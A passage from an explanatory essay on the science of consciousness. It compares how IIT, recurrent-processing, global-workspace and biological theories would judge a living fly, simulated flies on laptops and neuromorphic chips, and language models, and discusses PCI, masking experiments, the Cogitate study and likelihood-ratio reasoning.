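Functionalists have to decide whether these two versions perform the same computation. If the exact impulses matter, a small rounding error could change what the simulated fly experiences, or whether it experiences anything. If only the overall activity matters, a conscious copy might not need to reproduce a fly's brain neuron by neuron. Once they decide, they should reach the same verdict about a given computation on all three kinds of hardware.

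Under IIT, whether a simulation is conscious can depend on the hardware, but someone would have to analyse each chip. Loihi 2 doesn't use the central processor and shared memory of a conventional computer, yet its cores are digital circuits that could break up into tiny separate systems in the same way. A chip with a separate physical unit for every neuron and a direct connection for every synapse would be a better candidate for consciousness. Tononi and Koch claim that an electronic device with a brain's connections and dynamics would be conscious, and this could apply to such a chip even though no part of it is alive.

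Godfrey-Smith's verdict could change too, but probably not for Loihi 2, because the digital messages its cores exchange don't reproduce a brain's rhythms and fields. Some neuromorphic systems, such as BrainScaleS, use continuously varying electrical signals to imitate neurons. A large version with the fly's wiring might come closer to the physical activity he considers important.

If Seth is right that consciousness requires life, none of these chips is conscious. People who now agree that the simulation on a laptop feels nothing would disagree about an analogue chip with a separate unit for each of the fly's neurons. Supporters of IIT could have good reason to think it was conscious, and Godfrey-Smith might come to agree with them, but Seth would not, because the chip would have no body to keep alive.

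## What evidence could tell these cases apart

Six of the systems discussed so far differ in whether they have feedback loops and whether they are alive. In the table, the loop-free copy is assumed to have a separate physical unit for every neuron at every moment.

| System | Algorithmic recurrence | Physical recurrence | Sensorimotor loop | Living body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living fly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
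| Anaesthetised fly | Weakened | Same wiring, weaker slow feedback | No | Yes |
| Fly model on a laptop | Yes | Only the computer's own loops | Only with a virtual body | No |
| Same model on a neuromorphic chip | Yes | Partly, between cores | Only with a virtual body | No |
| Loop-free copy | No | No | Only with a body | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | No |

The next table shows what each theory suggests about whether each system is conscious. Some entries are inferences, because the theories' supporters haven't discussed all six systems.

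| System | Recurrent processing | Integrated information | Global workspace | Klein and Barron | Seth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living fly | Possibly | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Possibly |
| Anaesthetised fly | Probably not | Less than awake, or no | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Fly model on a laptop | Only if software loops count | No | Only if it broadcasts widely | Not yet | Probably not |
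| Same model on a neuromorphic chip | Only if software loops count | Probably not | Only if it broadcasts widely | Not yet | Probably not |
| Loop-free copy | Only if the function is enough | No | Only if broadcasting needs no loops | Only if the function is enough | Probably not |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |

The living fly and the laptop differ in both physical recurrence and life. Even if we somehow learnt that only the fly was conscious, we wouldn't know which difference was responsible. An analogue chip with the fly's wiring would separate the two, because it would have the physical recurrence without being alive.

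Researchers can use experiments to investigate whether feedback matters in insects and which theory is right about humans. It's much less clear how any experiment could show whether physical recurrence matters in addition to the algorithm.

### Switching off feedback in flies

Researchers have already silenced some of the fly's feedback neurons while leaving the rest of its brain alone. In *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila*, Henning, Ketkar and colleagues (2026) studied two types, C2 and C3, which carry inhibitory signals from the second stage of the fly's visual system back to the first. T4 and T5, which are further along, are the first neurons to respond selectively to the direction of movement. They normally react very little when the whole scene brightens, because nothing has moved. Silencing C2 or C3 made T4 react strongly to the brightening,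 and blocking the feedback also made T4 and T5 less selective for direction. Flies without working C2 neurons were worse at telling apart moving bright edges that followed each other quickly.

The same neurons affect how flies judge distance. *A screen for constituents of motor control and decision making in Drosophila* reports that blocking C2 or C3 made flies more likely to try to climb across gaps that were too wide for them. As a fly moves, nearby objects shift more across its eye than distant ones, so an exaggerated motion signal could make the far side of a gap seem closer than it is.

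These results show that feedback changes what the fly's visual system detects. But C2 and C3 each combine signals from only about three neighbouring columns of the eye's grid, too few to convey the shape of a large object. Their feedback seems more like the loop from V2 to V1 that adjusts sensitivity in monkeys than like the feedback that fills in a figure.

A longer loop runs through IB112, a neuron in the central brain that sends almost 90% of its output back to the lobula, a later part of the optic lobe. In *Social state gates vision using three circuit mechanisms in Drosophila*, researchers used heat to activate neurons that make female flies aggressive while using light to silence IB112. Silencing IB112 made the flies less aggressive, but that doesn't show whether it made other flies harder for them to see.

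The experimenters were studying motion, climbing and aggression, not whether a fly can pick out an object from a background with the same texture, which is the ability most relevant to Lamme's theory. The evidence from bees is even more limited. *Parallel motion vision pathways in the brain of a tropical bee* describes recordings from only seven neurons that seem to carry signals from the central brain back to the optic lobes, and they belonged to six types.

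### Masking a picture for an insect

Backward masking could test whether a fly misses a picture when another one interrupts the feedback signals. The effect can be hard to show even in mammals, as *Human-like perceptual masking is difficult to observe in rats* reports. But the Allen Institute trained 16 mice for a masking experiment, and Peter Kim of the institute describes a task in which a mask hid the location of a target from both mice and humans. People's mistakes matched their reports of how clearly they had seen the target. In mice, the effect required the visual cortex. Flies have no visual cortex, so a different structure would have to produce the same effect in them, and the result would be weaker evidence that the fly had lost an experience.

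*Contrast thresholds reveal different visual masking functions in humans and praying mantises* (Tarawneh, Nityananda and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of another kind of masking in insects, in which visual noise hides a moving pattern. Mantises don't respond to moving stripes of certain widths, but noise of the same widths can still interfere with their motion vision. A standard feedforward model of motion detection shows the same effect, so the effect doesn't require feedback. Backward masking in flies still seems to be untested.

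Experimenters would first have to find a picture that an insect recognises from a brief flash. *Can bees see at a glance* discusses evidence that honeybees search a scene item by item and slow down a lot when there are extra distractors. If bees have to scan, they might miss a brief picture even without a mask.

Suppose a fly can recognise a briefly flashed T, but fails when a mask follows 50 milliseconds later. The experimenters would need to check that early visual neurons still responded normally to the T. They couldn't simply silence C2 and see whether masking got stronger, because C2 helps the fly separate stimuli in quick succession. Without it, the T and the mask might blur together before the signal reached a later stage.

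A picture that the mask doesn't disrupt is also a stronger signal than one that it does, and flies may learn better from strong signals whether or not they are conscious of them. Experimenters can tell some human participants to look out for a faint cue, which makes them more likely to notice it without making the cue any stronger, but they can't give flies such instructions.

### Disturbing a brain and recording the response

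*Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* explains why recording a brain at rest may not be enough to tell whether it is conscious. Similar patterns of activity can occur in conscious and unconscious states, so it helps to disturb the brain and see how it reacts. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) uses this approach.

1. A magnetic pulse through the skull, or an electrical pulse inside it, activates a patch of cortex.
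2. Electrodes record how the activity spreads and changes.
3. An algorithm calculates how complex the response is, roughly by testing how far it can compress the record of where and when activity occurred.

If the response stays in one place, the record compresses to almost nothing. It also compresses well if every region reacts the same way. PCI is high only when the activity spreads and regions respond differently from one another.

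According to *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, PCI identifies consciousness in individual patients with few false alarms or misses. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports the first direct use of PCI in living non-human animals. PCI fell sharply in rats under general anaesthesia, as it does in humans.

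A related measure uses spontaneous brain activity, so it doesn't require a pulse. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* used brain scans to estimate integrated information between pairs of regions in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. The estimate fell under anaesthesia in all four species, except in mice given one combination of drugs. Estimates of Φ in flies also fell under anaesthesia, but they too came from spontaneous activity.

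A fly version of PCI is feasible, since researchers can activate chosen neurons with light and record from others, but nobody seems to have built one yet. Its scores wouldn't be comparable with human scores, but researchers could compare scores from the same fly when it is awake, asleep and anaesthetised. They could then silence the return neurons while the fly is awake. If the complexity of the response fell as far as it does under isoflurane, loss of feedback would be a good explanation for the drug's effect on the score.

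PCI is harder to interpret in a program. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* calculated it for a simulated human brain in simulated wakefulness, anaesthesia and deep sleep. The simulation responded less in the two unconscious states, as real brains do.

### Why swapping the hardware changes nothing you can test

Suppose engineers run the same fly model on a laptop and on a neuromorphic chip, and get the same impulses at the same simulated times. The virtual fly walks, grooms and eats identically in both runs, and PCI calculated from its simulated voltages is also the same. If the runs had differed, the engineers would have concluded that one machine hadn't carried out the algorithm exactly, not that physical recurrence had an effect.

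*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* sorts objections to conscious computers into three levels: what outputs a system gives for its inputs, which algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, so an objection about algorithms might apply to one and not the other. IIT's objection to computers is about hardware, so it can remain even when two systems sort the same list by the same method.

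The levels also explain some odd-looking combinations of views. You can believe that consciousness is a matter of computation and still deny that a laptop is conscious, if you think the computation has to be analogue. You can also reject computational functionalism and accept that a digital machine could be conscious, as long as its hardware meets the conditions you think consciousness requires.

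Using an involuntary response instead of spoken reports doesn't help. In some experiments on people, researchers first match a reflexive eye movement to what participants say they see, then use the eye movement alone. *Falsification and consciousness* treats this as another inference from the system's outputs, which are the same after the swap.

The remaining option is indirect evidence from humans. If a theory that requires physical recurrence predicted human consciousness far better than its rivals, we might trust it about computers too. But the physical loops in a human brain are also the loops in its computation, so a success for Lamme's theory would equally support the reading that consciousness requires physical loops and the reading that it requires only computational ones. IIT makes additional claims, some of which can be tested in people.

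### Testing two theories in 256 people

The largest such test, run by the Cogitate consortium, compared the predictions of IIT and global workspace theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on those predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

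The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button only when they saw one of two targets. All the pictures were easy to see. Brain scanners measured blood flow in 120 people and magnetic fields in 102, and electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment recorded directly from the brains of 34 patients.

The two theories disagree about where, when and how the brain represents a picture that someone is looking at.

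| | IIT's prediction | Global workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Mainly the back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex too | Category in both, orientation reliably only at the back |
| When | For as long as the picture is visible | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back, no second burst in front |
| Connections | Lasting synchrony between early and later visual areas | Brief synchrony between visual and prefrontal areas | Main analysis supported neither |

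A program could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using those in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50%. The program could also tell which way a face was pointing with about 95% accuracy using the electrodes at the back, but the prefrontal ones gave no useful information about this. Participants clearly saw which way the faces pointed, so supporters of the workspace theory need to explain how that was possible if the prefrontal cortex has to broadcast everything a person experiences.

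The missing second burst is a bigger problem for that theory. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis. The same method did detect such a pattern in visual areas, so insensitivity alone doesn't explain its absence in the prefrontal electrodes.

IIT did better on timing. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. But information about a face's direction faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen. Synchrony between early and later visual areas lasted less than 0.75 seconds, and most of it came from the two areas reacting to the same picture at once. Ferrante and colleagues consider this lack of lasting synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, but they note that only 12 of the electrodes they used for one connectivity analysis lay in V1 or V2. A less central analysis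 did find the brief prefrontal connection that the workspace theory predicts.

The study leaves the role of feedback mostly open. Synchrony doesn't indicate which way signals travel, so weak synchrony doesn't show that return signals were weak. Since participants saw every picture, the experimenters couldn't check whether return signals disappear when someone misses one. Lamme's theory might allow for a brief exchange between visual areas, but he would have to say what sustains the experience for the rest of the 1.5 seconds.

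Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that because several theories make the same predictions, an experiment can count against a prediction without distinguishing between the theories that share it. For example, IIT and recurrent processing theory both place visual experience at the back of the cortex, so finding information there supports them equally.

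The findings of Ferrante and colleagues are also limited as evidence about insects and computers, because they tested where each theory places consciousness in a human brain, not the mathematics of Φ or the general idea of a workspace. Supporters could change the location and keep the core idea. Flies and laptops have no cortex, so whether a theory counts them as conscious depends entirely on its core idea. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice. Single-neuron recordings in these animals could add detail that the human study lacked, but monkeys and mice also have a cortex.

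### How far a result should move you

Very little of this evidence proves anything, but it can still make consciousness more or less likely. A likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of a result if the system is conscious, divided by the probability of that result if the system isn't.

Suppose you start with a probability of 0.2 that some kind of animal is conscious. Out of 100 such kinds, you would expect 20 to be conscious. A test comes out positive for 80% of conscious kinds and 20% of the others, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. You would then expect 16 positive results from the 20 conscious kinds and 16 from the 80 others. Half of the positive results come from conscious kinds, so a positive result raises your probability to 0.5. In terms of odds,

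(0.2 / 0.8) × 4 = 1, or even odds.

A negative result also tells you something. It would come from 4 conscious kinds and 64 others, which lowers the probability to about 0.06.

If a result is equally likely either way, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.2. For example, if a system behaves identically after being moved from a laptop to a chip, its behaviour is not evidence about whether the move made it conscious.

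A second test with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability of consciousness from 0.5 to 0.8, but only if its results are independent of the first test's within both the conscious and the unconscious kinds. If the same short-term memory lets an animal pass both tests, the second result may add almost no evidence. In bees, learning across a time gap between stimuli and resisting distraction could both depend on how long a single memory trace lasts.

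### A fly, a thermostat and a language model

Chandaria and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to whole systems. They use 37 indicators, divided among the five levels by which they sort theories:

- **Behaviour** (nine indicators), such as reacting in proportion to events.
- **Computation** (seven), such as loops in the algorithm or a model of the world.
- **Physical causes** (seven), which ask whether the hardware itself has the features listed under computation.
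- **The living organism** (six), such as regulating its own body and being able to die.
- **The organism in its environment** (eight), such as using movement to control what it senses.

Algorithmic and physical recurrence therefore count separately. For each level, the model estimates the probability that the system has whatever theories at that level consider sufficient for consciousness. You then decide how likely each level is to be the one that matters, and take a weighted average. If you put 60% on computation and 40% on the living organism, a system that scores 0.9 and 0.1 on these gets

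0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

Chandaria and colleagues tried the method on several examples. The table's last two columns put 40% on each of the two levels named.

| System | Equal weights | Behaviour and computation | Organism and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult human | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model, generous reading | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
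| Language model, sceptical reading | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Thermostat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Chandaria and colleagues call the indicator values "fabricated" and use them only to show how the method works. They also took the strength of each indicator from an earlier model and deliberately exaggerated it, which pushes the results towards 0 and 1. The result of 0.913 is therefore not a usable estimate of the probability that a fly is conscious.

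The examples still help show what a verdict depends on. On the generous reading, the language model has most of the behavioural and computational indicators but none of those for physical causes, because it runs on a von Neumann computer. The fly has only four of the seven computational indicators and four of the seven for physical causes, but it scores highly because it has all six for a living organism and nearly all of those for its environment.

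One of those six is "valenced affect", or states that are good or bad for the animal. In the example, flies have it because they approach some things and avoid others. Adolphs's objection to the bumblebee experiment also applies here, since an animal can evaluate things without feeling anything. Many simple robots have valenced affect if it means only approach and avoidance, but if it means feeling, then saying that flies have it assumes they are conscious, which is what the indicator is meant to help determine.

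In the model, evidence at one level also changes the probabilities at the others. If a system has what one level requires, the next level up has a probability of 0.8, and if it doesn't, 0.2. Suppose your probability for the living-organism level is 0.2. Learning for certain that a system has what this level requires gives the physical-causes level a probability of 0.8. Learning instead that it has what the physical-causes level requires raises the living-organism level only from 0.2 to 0.5. Evidence about a fly's body therefore raises the fly's other scores more than evidence about a language model's conversation raises the language model's.

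Chandaria and colleagues say this asymmetry follows from the levels themselves, because a detailed description determines a coarser one but not vice versa. This is true of a stricter version of their model, in which meeting a deeper level's requirements guarantees the level above. They dropped the guarantee because people with complete locked-in syndrome are conscious but can't move at all. In the version they used for the examples, the size of the asymmetry depends on the starting probability. If you start at 0.5 instead of 0.2, learning about either level raises the probability of the other to 0.8.

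Chandaria and colleagues didn't assess a simulated fly. An excellent simulation on a laptop would keep the fly's indicators for behaviour and computation but lose those for physical causes and life, so its score would depend heavily on the weight given to each level. Their method can't determine those weights, and they assume that facts about a particular system don't help to decide which level matters. Someone who puts all the weight on computation and someone who puts it all on physical causes could therefore disagree about the simulated fly indefinitely.

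### From humans to insects and machines

Every likelihood ratio has to come from cases in which we already know who is conscious, which in practice means people. An indicator that works well in people may mean something else in a bee or a program, and Chandaria and colleagues distinguish three possibilities.

- The indicator may not apply. A fly can't describe what it saw, and its silence isn't evidence that it saw nothing. The ratio should be 1.
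- It may apply but have another explanation. A language model can describe pain because it learnt from human descriptions of pain.
- It may apply and mean roughly what it means in people, in which case the human ratio is a reasonable starting point.

The decapitated cockroaches that learn helplessness are an example of the second possibility. Chittka and colleagues suggest improving the indicator by testing whether antidepressants relieve the helplessness. These drugs relieve such states in some intact insects, but would be unlikely to do so in an animal whose brain is disconnected. Helplessness that the drug relieves is therefore more informative than helplessness alone, though the drug might still act on a brain that feels nothing.

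Similar anatomy isn't a reliable guide to function. Chittka and colleagues point out that chimpanzees have the brain areas that people use for speech but can't talk. If similar structures can function so differently in close relatives, comparing the insect central complex to the vertebrate midbrain also requires evidence about what each one does.

One reply is to extend the tests gradually. Chandaria and colleagues describe starting with people, moving to slightly less familiar cases, and checking at each step whether the indicators still agree. Researchers have extended PCI from humans to rats in this way. If PCI, masking and flexible learning all appeared and disappeared together in people, monkeys and mice, that would be a reason to try them in bees.

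The strategy can be difficult to apply even to rats, which don't easily show the human pattern in masking tests. Agreement between tests can also be misleading, since an anaesthetised animal might fail them all simply because it isn't alert.

Another reply is to settle for probabilities and collect many kinds of evidence. Chittka and colleagues trace this approach to Forel and conclude that insects are increasingly likely to have some form of experience. Their evidence includes bees that react to an ambiguous signal as if it predicted something bad after a simulated predator attack, and something good after a surprise reward. These reactions have little to do with memory across a gap, so they should add more than another conditioning experiment would. It is hard to say how much more without knowing how often unconscious animals react the same way.

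For machines, there is no gradual series of cases to follow, and engineers can build in any indicator they know about, whether or not it comes with experience. Internal measurements are harder to fake than conversation, but people who disagree about whether hardware matters would still interpret a measure like PCI differently. A functionalist could take a high PCI in a simulated brain as some evidence that the simulation is conscious. A supporter of IIT would expect the same score whether or not the computer was conscious, and would give it a likelihood ratio of 1.
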